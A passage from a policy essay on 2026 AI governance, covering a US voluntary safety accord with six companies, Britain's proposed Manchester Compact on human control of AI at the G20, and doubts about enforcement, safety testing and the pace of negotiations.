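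In September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism. The accord leaves the leading companies to regulate themselves, much as Karpf feared.

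Britain is trying to start with principles that many countries could accept. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. Burnham wants a deal at the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the proposed Manchester Compact would cover people's ability to step in, incident reporting and independent safety checks. This is a step toward a verified agreement, and the G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and Russia. But it works by consensus and cannot punish a member that breaks its word.

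Human control also isn't enough to prevent misuse, since a terrorist with an obedient AI has complete control of it. The independent checks could help if they tested whether a model gives dangerous assistance and whether its safeguards survive tampering. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Inspectors might therefore confirm that a company had followed the rules without knowing whether its model was safe.

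Negotiations may also take too long. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If open-weight models match today's leading models at hacking during 2027, as the NCSC expects, anyone may be able to download a model with that ability before the G20 has agreed on what to check.
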